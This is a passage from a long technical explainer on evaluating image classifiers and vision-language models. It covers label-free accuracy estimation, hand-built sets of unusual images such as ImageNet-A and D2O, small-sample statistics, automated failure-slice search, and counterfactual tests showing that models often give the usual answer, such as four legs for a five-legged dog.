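| Average confidence, without a threshold | 12.3 points |

FRAP's lead is narrow, and it was the most accurate method on only 6 of the 18 combinations. It was much better than the others on new photos of CIFAR-10's classes, where it was off by 2.1 points. On handwritten digits it was off by 12.4 points, while a simple comparison of average confidence on old and new images was off by 2.0. When random probabilities replaced CLIP's, FRAP still did slightly better than thresholded confidence, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for only part of its performance.

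Another approach uses agreement between classifiers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy on old and new images followed a straight line, agreement did too, and on most datasets the two lines had the same slope and position. A developer with several networks can therefore use the agreement line to predict accuracy on new images. On Camelyon17 and the wildlife cameras, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, so a poor fit in agreement is a sign that the prediction shouldn't be trusted.

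*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods, including thresholded confidence, COTT and agreement, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It tested how well each method's scores ranked models or datasets by true accuracy. Most methods did well on artificial damage such as blur and noise, which earlier papers had used most often to test them. The methods generally failed on natural changes, such as new camera locations, backgrounds and groups of people. Damage tends to make a picture harder to read, so a classifier may become less sure of its answers, whereas a new background can supply a clear but misleading clue.

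No method can predict failure on new images in every case without labels for those images. Fergus's two very different accuracy figures for DeepFaune came from the same photos and the same model answers, so any estimate based only on the photos and answers would have been the same for both.

Labelling a few images is often a better use of effort. If a developer labels about 40 new images chosen independently and at random, the accuracy estimate will be off by at most about 6 percentage points on average, which matches FRAP's average error. Forty images are far too few to measure recall for a rare cancer, but FRAP doesn't estimate recall at all.

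## What can a set of deliberately unusual images show?

Labelling a few dozen random images from a new site gives a rough estimate of accuracy there, but is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose 0.1% of the images a classifier receives show a vehicle lying on its side, and the classifier mislabels 80% of those. A random sample of 10,000 images would contain about ten such vehicles and eight mistakes on them. If the classifier also gets 5% of ordinary images wrong, those eight mistakes would be hard to notice among about 500 others. Someone who suspects that overturned vehicles are a problem will learn more by collecting 20 photos of them.

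A qualitative test set is a small, hand-chosen collection of unusual images, meant to show which inputs a classifier gets wrong and what it mistakes them for. It can't be used to estimate the classifier's overall error rate, because the mix of images depends on what the collector chose, not on how often such images turn up in use.

### Building the set

The first step is to list what the training images have in common. The ranger might write down that nearly all the foxes are on one path, in daylight and in full view. Such patterns are easy to overlook, and people who judge an image on its own may call it unusual when the training set is full of similar ones. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, therefore built a tool that shows each image beside typical examples of its class and beside the most similar images from any class. After annotating 10,000 images, they listed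 20 kinds of atypicality in four categories: unusual content (the largest category), a partly hidden object, poor image quality, and unusual framing, such as an odd vantage point. A developer could use these four categories as a checklist.

The next step is to break one regularity at a time. If the classifier misses a fox photographed at night, in snow and half behind a tree, the ranger can't tell which of these caused the mistake. Isolating one cause is hard with real photos, as the CounterAnimals dataset shows. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the dataset has 45 animal classes, each photographed in both common and uncommon surroundings, and CLIP models do much worse on the uncommon ones. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on the background can't explain the whole gap. Animals in unusual places may also be further away, worse lit or in a different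 pose.

Each odd image also needs an ordinary partner of the same class, ideally showing the same object. Without one, a developer who sees the classifier fail on an overturned bus doesn't know whether it would have recognised that bus upright. Pairs also let a small set provide fairly strong evidence. Suppose a classifier labels all 20 ordinary images correctly and 6 of their 20 odd partners incorrectly. If the oddness made no difference, each of those six mistakes would have been equally likely to fall on either image of its pair, and the chance of all six falling on the odd images would be 1 in 64 (½⁶). The developer can be fairly confident that the change causes failures, but still knows little about how often.

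People should then try to label the unusual images without being told the intended labels. As with any test set, the images must also stay out of training.

### Choosing images with or without a classifier

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used a classifier to choose the photos in ImageNet-A, the best-known collection of difficult photos. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, they describe downloading photos of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ten crops of each photo. They deleted the photo if the networks got any crop right or if either gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then allowed each confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, at most 15 times so that no single one would dominate the set, and picked clear photos by hand.

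The dragonfly images came from 81,413 downloaded photos. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the final selection left 80. The final set contains about one in every thousand of the downloaded dragonfly photos, and a classifier's score on it doesn't show how often it misclassifies dragonfly photos in general.

The photos are more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes classifiers make. Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate photos and found classifiers that associated feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Classifiers labelled photos of a swimming alligator as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

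Borji (2023) collected odd images for *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* without using a classifier to choose them. Borji searched the web using terms for places, materials, decades and odd appearances (such as "odd helmet") and added pictures from image generators. D2O has 8,060 images in 36 categories, 29 of which are also in ImageNet. Many of the images are drawings, sculptures or objects made of strange materials.

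| | ImageNet-A | D2O |
|---|---|---|
| How the images were chosen | Photos that ResNet-50 got wrong | Odd images, whatever a classifier made of them |
| Size | 7,500 images, 200 classes | 8,060 images, 36 categories |
| Average accuracy of ten classifiers | about 5% | about 30% |
| Best of the ten | about 40% | about 60% |

The ImageNet-A scores in this table are Borji's and cover only the 393 photos in 11 classes that the two sets share. The classifier that scored 60% on D2O scored 85.4% on ImageNet, a drop of about 25 points. Borji compares the 60% with the best ImageNet accuracy at the time, 91%, but a different classifier achieved that, which makes the gap 31 points. Borji scored leniently, accepting a label such as "wall clock" for any clock.

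Borji argues that ImageNet-A measures worst-case performance, while D2O reflects the average case. D2O doesn't depend on the mistakes of one network, but Borji emphasised odd items while collecting it. Someone who searched for fewer clay sculptures and more ordinary helmets would have got a figure higher than 60%. The 60% is an average over Borji's searches, and no wider population of images is known to have the same mix.

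### What cropping did to the scores

Clutter may make ObjectNet harder. To test whether it does the same for ImageNet-A, Borji cut out the object in each of the 393 photos and ran the classifiers on the cut-outs. Accuracy rose in every class, even though the cut-outs had low resolution.

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) measures a similar effect. Enlarging each ImageNet-A photo and keeping only its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Any change of view would probably have helped somewhat, because the photos were selected for ResNet-50's errors on particular crops. That probably explains only a little of the gain, since a newly trained ResNet-50 scored only 2.17% on the unchanged photos. Many of the failures therefore came from a small object or a busy scene, though ResNet-50 still misclassified 85% of the enlarged photos.

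*ImageNet-Hard* then assembled a new test from images that classifiers miss even at the most helpful zoom. Leading classifiers of the time that worked at the standard resolution of 224 by 224 pixels scored below 19% on it.

### How little twenty images can establish

Suppose a classifier fails on 6 of 20 photos of overturned vehicles. The obvious estimate of its failure rate on such photos is 30%, but many other rates would fit. A true rate *p* is consistent with *k* failures in *n* images, at the usual 95% level, if

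|k − np| ≤ 1.96 × √(np(1 − p)),

meaning that the observed number of failures lies within about two standard deviations of the expected number. At a true rate of 15%, we would expect 3 failures, give or take 1.6. At 52%, we would expect 10.4, give or take 2.2. Six is just about compatible with either, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

A perfect score on 30 such photos is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A classifier that fails on 10% of such photos would still classify all 30 correctly about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). A perfect score therefore rules out failure rates much above 10%, but not a rate of 5%, which might be far too high for the task.

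Both calculations assume that the photos are independent random draws from all photos of overturned vehicles, but photos from a web search aren't. News editors may prefer dramatic wrecks in good light, and several photos may be frames from the same video. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives, and nobody can calculate how much larger from the photos.

### Weighing a rare failure

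If overturned vehicles make up 0.1% of the images a classifier receives in use and it misclassifies 80% of them, they contribute 0.08 percentage points to its error rate. A developer who cared only about accuracy could reasonably ignore them and work on more common mistakes.

These mistakes matter if each one does enough harm. In a million images, 1,000 would show an overturned vehicle, and the classifier would mislabel 800 of those. With an error rate of 5% on everything else, it would make about 50,000 other mistakes. The 800 would account for more than half the total harm only if each did over 62 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That is hard to imagine in an app that sorts holiday photos, but easy to imagine in a car that has to brake for whatever is lying in the road.

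A qualitative test set can't show how often overturned vehicles appear (the 0.1%) or how serious each error is. The 80% failure rate is also uncertain if it comes from 16 failures in 20 photos, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. But across that range, the contribution to overall error only varies from about 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points. A guess about how often vehicles overturn could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a developer would do better to spend the next day measuring that frequency than collecting more photos of wrecks.

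### Images selected against one classifier

Suppose classifiers A and B each get 90% of images right, and B shares 40% of A's mistakes. If a developer builds a test set from A's mistakes, A scores 0% on it and B scores 60%. If the developer uses B's mistakes instead, the scores are reversed. The difference comes entirely from how the developer chose the images. Ollikka and colleagues' comparison of people and networks had a milder form of this problem.

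Hendrycks and colleagues found that their photos were hard for other classifiers too. ResNet-152, a deeper version of the network used for filtering, scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, which has a different design called a transformer, scored 28.2%. On ordinary photos of the same 200 classes, classifiers usually score 90% or more.

Shared training data probably explains much of this overlap. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used one network to find misleading features in ImageNet, such as feeders that networks treat as evidence of a hummingbird, and then collected real photos containing them. Every network trained only on ImageNet relied heavily on these features, so the paper attributes the problem mainly to the training set. Networks first trained on a larger collection relied on the features less, but still relied on them.

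*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models by how much their accuracy on each class suffered from such features. The average correlation between two models was 0.69, and CLIP models used without further training correlated least with the rest. The photos that one ImageNet classifier misclassifies therefore indicate another's weaknesses fairly well, but indicate those of a model trained on data from the web less well.

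### Can people label the images?

Selecting photos that a classifier gets wrong also tends to collect photos whose labels are wrong or debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to prevent this by avoiding overlapping classes, such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house", and by having graduate students memorise the class list before choosing photos. They estimate that the students' accuracy on ImageNet-A was about 90%, which would mean that people disagree with the official label about one time in ten.

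Three annotators saw each D2O image together with its label and agreed that every label was correct. This rules out plain labelling errors, but confirming that a picture shows a rabbit is easier than recognising the rabbit without being told. A person who needed the label to recognise it might have made the same mistake as the classifier without it.

As with DeepFaune's squirrels, the score also depends on which labels count as correct. Borji ran a Microsoft object detector on 138 images of giraffes. It labeled 30 of them "giraffe", 46 "mammal" and 15 "animal". Borji counted all three labels as correct, which gives a score of 66%. Counting only "giraffe" would give 22%.

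### Leakage and ageing

Borji tried to keep D2O out of training data in two ways. Its licence forbids tuning a model on the images, and each image has a one-pixel green border that marks it as test material. But a licence doesn't stop an automated program from collecting the images, and Borji found many of the originals on the open web, where copies have no border.

ImageNet-A's photos have been public for years, and scores on it have risen greatly. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three of the strongest recent CLIP-style models.

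| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| PE-core G | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% |
| MoE-ViE-H | 85.1% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 93.2% |

These models do better on photos chosen to be difficult than on ordinary ImageNet photos, partly because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes and Hendrycks and colleagues left out near-identical ones, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Still, 93% is about what ordinary classifiers score on ordinary photos of those 200 classes, and it is slightly above the estimate for people. MoE-ViE-H gets about 510 of the 7,500 photos wrong, and some of those probably have doubtful labels, so the set is now of little use for finding where the best models fail.

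ImageNet-A is still hard for smaller models. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small CLIP-style network that scored 67.5% on ImageNet but only 27.8% on ImageNet-A. A larger network, which also divides the picture into finer squares, scored 79.7% on ImageNet and 72.4% on ImageNet-A. Its gain on ImageNet-A was more than three times its gain on ImageNet. The finer squares may have helped with small objects in cluttered scenes, though the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the network's size.

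Some of the high scores could be due to leakage, where a model has trained on the test photos. MoE-ViE learned from 3.5 billion pairs of images and text, and nobody can tell from a score alone whether it reflects leakage or better recognition. The best check is to rebuild the test set with new photos, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Searching the training data for copies of the test photos also helps, but usually only the model's developers can do it.

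Training a model on unusual images does not necessarily help it recognise other unusual images. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. If larger models behave the same way, training on a leaked test set would raise a model's score without making it much better at recognising unusual things.

### The choice of oddities

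*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on 2,813 images whose subject is hard to make out. The images are of 12 kinds, including words hidden in landscapes, abstract portraits and animals drawn with typed characters. The paper adds 800 ordinary photos of animals for comparison. Two of the 12 kinds are altered versions of those photos, so the set comes close to the pairing described earlier.

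| | Average of 11 models | Seven people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary animal photos | 78.4% | not tested |
| The animals as sparse black-and-white patches | 76.6% | 71.4% |
| The animals drawn with typed characters | 14.5% | 68.6% |
| All 12 unusual kinds | 18.7% | 66.4% |

The models did almost as well on the black-and-white patches as on the photos, and slightly better than the people, but most of them failed on the pictures made of typed characters. The pictures show the same kinds of animals, so the difference can't come from the subject. Pu and colleagues suggest that the patches preserve an animal's outline and remove distracting texture, while the typed version requires a model to combine many separate characters into a shape.

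Pu and colleagues kept only about 40% of the altered pictures, discarding those that people couldn't recognise or that had come out badly, but compared them with all 800 ordinary photos, so the two sets aren't exactly paired. Eleven very different models all scored between 74% and 81% on the ordinary photos, although any of them should easily recognise a photo of a zebra or a panda. Some of the 20 or so points they lost may be due to the labels or the list of accepted names.

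The results for people are based on few answers. The seven participants gave 35 answers for each kind of picture, so the difference between 71.4% and 68.6% is a single answer. Together they saw 120 images, 13 of which nobody identified correctly. Evidently, people who screen pictures knowing what each one is supposed to show let through some that others can't recognise.

A model's average score on unusual images depends heavily on which kinds of image the set contains. GLM-5V-Turbo, which had the highest overall score (29.7%), recognised 88.2% of the black-and-white animals but none of the typed ones, while GPT-4o recognised 47.4% of the typed ones. A set made only of those two kinds could give GLM-5V-Turbo any score from 0% to 88%, depending on the mix. The models' rankings on one of the 12 kinds had little relation to their rankings on another (average correlation 0.16).

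Newer versions weren't reliably better either. GPT-5.5 recognised only 0.9% of the typed animals, far fewer than GPT-4o, although the two did equally well on ordinary photos. Earlier successes may not hold in a new version, so developers should rerun old qualitative tests when they upgrade a model.

Pu and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested them on 24 other visual tasks, such as completing jigsaws and matching overlapping shapes. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard versions and 80.6% on non-standard ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. These tasks are too different from hidden words and typed animals to predict how the same models would do on *GestaltBench*, but the results are a reason not to treat 18.7% as the current state of the art.

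### Searching for failures automatically

People can only test the oddities they think of. Automated methods instead look for error slices, which *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines as coherent groups of images on which a classifier consistently does worse. In an error slice, images of one class that share an attribute, such as a particular X-ray view, have a much higher error rate than images of that class without it. The paper's method looks for such attributes in medical images using written reports and patient records.

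*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that first estimates whether an image has each property on a list, such as "lake background" or "medium size", and then chooses a label from those estimates alone. For the images the classifier got wrong, the method finds the properties that would most change its answers if altered. It then groups the mistakes by those properties and uses them to describe each group.

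They tested it on datasets where the weak groups are known, such as landbirds on water in Waterbirds. For each known group, they took the best-matching group that a method had found and measured what share of its ten most typical images belonged to the known group. The table gives this share for one version of the two-stage classifier. MNIST-Sum is a set of paired handwritten digits that the classifier has to add.

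| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE did best on three of the four datasets and about as well as GEORGE on MetaShift. It also found groups that nobody had planted. In MNIST-Sum, the classifier often misread a 3 on the right as a 2. In Waterbirds, the classifier mislabelled landbirds it had judged to be medium-sized, because about 94% of the medium-sized birds in that dataset are waterbirds. Background alone would not fully explain these errors, since the classifier correctly labelled about 80% of the landbirds on water.

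These scores probably overstate how well such methods work on a new problem. Zhang (2025), in *GH-ESD*, objects that the usual tests rely on simplified patterns, such as those in Waterbirds and CelebA. A developer with a new dataset also doesn't know which group is the "best match" and has to inspect them all. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a good list of properties, so it may miss a failure whose cause isn't on the list. They could judge the newly found groups only by looking at examples.

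Other methods need less preparation. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for words that most strongly evoke a class in the classifier, without using its training data, and then uses CLIP to find matching images. It beat earlier methods at finding the weak group in CelebA and did about as well as they did on Waterbirds. *From What to How* (2025) flagged internal components of CLIP that contributed more strongly than expected to a confident label. People inspected these components and found over 220 failures of four kinds. Some involved misleading visual cues, but others came from language, such as "crane" meaning both a bird and a machine, or from writing in the picture. A search for unusual photographs alone could easily have missed the confusions over words.

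Programs can also write the test questions or make the images. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained one model to ask another questions about images, rewarding it for finding mistakes. This method found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and its failures involved 11 skills that no other method had explored. A third model judged the answers, so some of these failures may be the judge's own errors. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses image generators to make test pictures for object, face and driving models. ImageNet-D, another generated set, puts objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool. Generators make it easy to change one thing at a time, but someone still has to check that each picture shows what it should. Borji, for example, kept only generated pictures of good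 quality and rejected images such as a dog with three eyes.

Any automated search will also find groups that look weak only by chance. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% on every kind of image, and a program examines 200 groups of 20 images each. The classifier has about a 1.1% chance of making six or more mistakes on a given group, so on average the program will find about two groups with an apparent error rate of 30% or higher. The developer can check a suspicious group by collecting 20 new images that fit its description. If the weakness was due to chance, the classifier will usually make about two mistakes on the new images.

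## Do vision-language models look at the image or give the usual answer?

A vision-language model asked how many legs the dog in a photo has may count them, or it may recognise a dog and give the usual number. Both methods give "four" for an ordinary photo, but a second picture of the same dog with a fifth leg can distinguish them. A model that counts will answer "five", while one that gives the usual number will answer "four" again.

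The altered picture is a counterfactual image, meaning an image of a familiar subject changed so that the usual answer is wrong. The bias rate is the share of answers to such images that give the usual answer anyway. If a model counts correctly on a share *c* of the questions and gives the usual answer on the rest, then

accuracy on ordinary images = 100%,

accuracy on altered images = *c*,

bias rate = 1 − *c*.

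Accuracy on ordinary images doesn't depend on *c*. Real models also miscount, so their accuracy and bias rate on altered images add up to less than 100%, and the remainder gives some idea of how often this happens.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered 132 questions about 66 unaltered pictures. The researchers then asked similar questions about altered pictures, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes.

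| Task | Average accuracy | Average bias rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals with one leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Parts of car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars or stripes on national flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Pieces on a chessboard with one removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Yes/no questions about optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
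| Shapes in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average of the seven tasks | 17.1% | 75.7% |

The overall average overstates how well the models did on familiar objects, because it includes the illusions and the grids. Half of the illusion pictures were the original illusions, for which the well-known answer is right, so the models' 51% accuracy is about what guessing would give. In the grids, the tempting answer came from the neighbouring cells instead of general knowledge. On the other five tasks, accuracy averaged 9% and the bias rate averaged 87%.

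Asking again didn't help much. When Vo and colleagues ran two of the models five times on every question, the models gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time and rated their confidence at 91% on average. The researchers also showed all five models the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

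People also fall back on the usual number when they have little time to look, much as they misread unusual poses after a brief glimpse. Among 78 participants, those who saw each picture for two seconds counted the legs correctly on 94% of the animals with extra legs. Those who saw it for 0.2 seconds were correct on 50%, and their bias rate was 34%.

### Matched pairs in CounterCount

Vo and colleagues had far fewer ordinary pictures than altered ones, and some of their tasks required large counts, such as the 19 lines on each side of a Go board. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) matched their pictures more closely and used mostly small counts. They used an image generator to make an ordinary picture, such as a rabbit with two ears, and then change one count while keeping viewpoint, lighting and background the same. They checked every picture by hand and ended up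 with 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, from spiders to the Starbucks logo.

Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, a model anyone can download, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures. A developer who compared the two on ordinary pictures alone would have chosen Sonnet 5, even though it scored 17 points lower on the altered ones.

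The models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their answers to altered pictures and some other wrong count in 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the usual count. Each question offered four options, so a model picking a wrong option at random would have chosen the usual count only a third of the time. When the models had to supply their own number, about 74% of their errors were still the usual count, so the options weren't responsible.

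People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, though the test conditions somewhat favored them. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which would be right over 99% of the time even if each person were independently right only 75% of the time. The participants had also passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew that strange counts might come up. But Vo and colleagues' participants answered individually and still got 94% after two seconds, so voting can't explain most of the gap.

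Models gave the usual count for 73% of altered insects and other crawling creatures but for only 9% of altered houses. This makes sense if models give the usual count more often when the real number rarely varies, since nearly every insect has six legs while the number of chimneys differs from house to house. The bias rate was also higher when the edit removed something, such as a dog's leg (64 to 67%), than when it added something (22 to 36%).

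### What makes a model give the usual answer?

If recognising the subject triggers the usual answer, hiding the subject should improve accuracy. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, or changed them so much that a flag, for instance, no longer looked like that country's flag. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the bias rate fell from 76% to 35%. They concluded that the background leads models to give the usual answer. But other wrong answers also rose, from 7% to 27%, so in net terms about half of the usual answers that disappeared were replaced by correct counts and the other half by different mistakes.

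Alzahrani and colleagues tried five changes of their own. The table gives their average effect on the altered pictures when models chose from four options.

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the subject "animal" or "object" instead of naming it | 16 | almost none | almost none |
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
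| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Switching on the model's reasoning mode | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Increasing attention to the altered part | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

The first result suggests that the picture, rather than the wording of the question, leads the model to give the usual number. However, Vo and colleagues found that replacing neutral descriptions with names such as "Sudoku" lowered the accuracy of two models by 4.8 points on average. Most of that drop came from chess pieces and flags. Naming made no difference for animals, where the models were already almost always wrong. A name may matter more when the subject is unclear from the picture than when it is obvious, as in a photo of a parrot.

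Blurring helped only a little, perhaps because a bird's leg still looks like a bird's leg when the rest of the picture is blurred. The warning to count only what they could see raised the models' average to just 53.8%. It made almost no difference to people, who were already nearly always right. Vo and colleagues gained 1.9 points by telling models not to rely on prior knowledge, and 2.7 by asking them to double-check.

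Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each part of its input contributes to the next step of its calculation. In the two models that Alzahrani and colleagues examined, the altered part received more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong (35% more in one model and 20% more in the other). This could mean that neglecting the part causes the mistake, or that both happen more often in difficult pictures. To test the first possibility, they increased the attention directly. For a part of the picture that would normally get a share *a* of the attention, multiplying its weight by α gives a new share of

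α*a* / (α*a* + 1 − *a*).

If a tail has 5% of the attention, tripling its weight raises its share to about 14%. Accuracy rose in all 14 models, which is evidence of a causal effect. The average gain of 3.3 points is probably a little too high, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best one. They call the result an upper bound. The method requires somebody to mark the altered part by hand, so it can't yet help with a new photo.

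More attention to the right part of an image doesn't always produce the right answer. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five rings in a picture of an Audi logo with an extra ring, but still answered "four", the number in the real logo.

Using a larger model does not reliably fix this problem. Vo and colleagues found higher bias rates in the larger models of two families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL. In *CounterCount*, larger models did better than smaller ones within most families, but larger Gemma-3 models did worse. The families that got worse with size are mostly older than those that improved, so newer training methods may have changed the pattern.

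### Failing to see and failing to use what was seen

A model that answers "four" when asked to count the legs of a five-legged dog may have no usable information about the fifth leg, or the information may be present in its calculations but have too little influence on the answer. A sharper camera or a better vision component might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using only the output of the vision component of LLaVA-OneVision, a small vision-language model. The classifier was right 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time and answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the vision component detects the extra leg and the language component overrides it.

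That conclusion may be too strong. An image generator had added the fifth leg by editing, while the four-legged animals presumably came straight from the generator. The simple classifier could have learned to recognise traces of this editing, which would be a shortcut like the hospital tokens in the pneumonia X-rays. LLaVA-OneVision also counted poorly in general. It was right only 66% of the time when choosing between four and five plain rectangles, which have no usual number.

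Drawing several answers from a model is another way to look for hidden information. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that three models were 15 to 22 percentage points more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts than in a single attempt. The paper concludes that perception is not the bottleneck. But repeated guessing would produce some of this gain. A model guessing at random among four options would have a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

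Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They put worked examples in the prompt before the question, each a different picture with its correct answer. The examples included both ordinary and altered pictures, and each possible answer appeared about equally often. The examples contained no information about the picture in the question, so if they led a model to the right answer, the model must already have been able to detect the details it needed in that picture.

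With 16 examples, the largest model tested, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27 points on altered pictures and 3 points on ordinary ones. On the counting task, it gained 29 points on altered pictures and lost 6 on ordinary ones. If the model had merely learned to avoid the usual answer, it would have done far worse on the ordinary pictures, where the usual answer is right. Testing both kinds of picture was useful because the gain on altered pictures alone could not have ruled that out.

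So a large share of the bigger models' mistakes come from failing to use the visual information they have. Smaller models gained less, and Wang and colleagues found that examples help little when a model lacks the underlying skill. Qwen3-VL 4B gained 11 points on altered counting pictures but lost 6 on ordinary ones, so its improvement may come more from a change in which answers it favoured than from better use of the image.

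Vo and colleagues had earlier tried giving models just two examples, a four-legged animal and a five-legged one, with poor results. GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals rose from 10% to 25%, but o4-mini's stayed below 2%, and its answers sometimes contradicted the label on the five-legged example. Adding a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 61%. This is weak evidence that the model counted the legs, because a model that has just been shown a five-legged example can guess "five" once the hint rules out "four".

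Testing each step separately also works for other kinds of question. Another group, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), studied questions about facts that aren't visible in the picture, such as where a pictured insect lives, in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* They checked whether a model could recognise the insect, then whether it could answer once the question named it. When they used a model's internal signals to predict which step would fail and chose a remedy to match, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points.

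### Could counting or image editing be to blame?

Counting is a known weakness of these models. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), none of 18 models gave the exact number of animals in more than 24.2% of pictures, and always giving the same number would have been right 8.9% of the time. Some of those pictures show crowds, including one with 180 bees, but accuracy in *CounterCount* also fell as the numbers grew, from 69% for altered counts of two to 20% for seven or more.

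Miscounting by one could look like a preference for the usual answer, but it doesn't fully explain the errors on Vo and colleagues' animals, about 96% of which were the usual number. A model that miscounts five legs by one will say "four", the usual number, or "six". If it overcounted and undercounted equally often, only about half of its errors would be "four". A tendency to undercount could explain some of the difference, but not the strong bias when a part is missing, because a model that undercounts the legs of a three-legged dog should say "two".

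Wang and colleagues also found the problem outside counting. They tested colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. A model might, for example, call a diamond-shaped stop sign an octagon. In every task, examples in the prompt raised the two largest models' accuracy more on altered pictures than on ordinary ones.

Image generators can also produce flawed test pictures, with a half-formed leg or an ambiguous shadow. They tend to draw the usual version of an object too: when Vo and colleagues prompted one for an Audi with five rings, it often drew four. In both main studies, people checked the pictures and rejected the bad ones. Wang and colleagues were stricter and kept a picture only if two people who didn't know the intended label both gave that label.

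Vo and colleagues drew the flags, chessboards and game boards with ordinary computer code, so poor editing can't explain the results on those images. Accuracy on flags and game boards was under 10%. It remains unclear how well models would do on real photos of exceptions, such as three-legged dogs. Such photos exist on the web with captions that mention the missing leg, so models may have learned about this exception but not about five-legged pumas. Alzahrani and colleagues used generated pictures because real photos that differ in only one count are extremely hard to find.

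### When the usual answer is sensible

Almost every dog has four legs, so a model that answers "four" by default will rarely be wrong. By Bayes' rule, a strong prior for four legs should also outweigh weak evidence, such as a shadow that looks like a fifth leg.

This defence works for blurred or cluttered photos, but the pictures in these tests were clear enough for people to count almost perfectly. A model that weighed the picture against the rarity of five-legged dogs should also have changed many of its answers when warned that some pictures were altered, but accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. Worked examples had a much larger effect, perhaps because they showed the model what to do as well as how common alterations were.

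*CounterCount* told models to count only what was visible, and they still got nearly half the altered pictures wrong. That warning removes most of the ambiguity in a question like how many legs "this parrot" has, which might otherwise be a question about parrots in general.

The harm from giving the usual answer depends on why someone is asking. "Eight" is a good answer for a child who wants to know how many legs a spider has, even if the photo hides one. A printer who photographs a flag to check whether a stripe is missing already knows the usual number, so a model that repeats it is useless to them.

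### Reasoning and image tools

The main comparison in *CounterCount* had reasoning switched off, which puts models at a disadvantage. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for four downloadable models, the gain was only 3.8 points, from a single run. They didn't test the study's two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning on, so the 47.5% may understate what Sonnet 5 can do.

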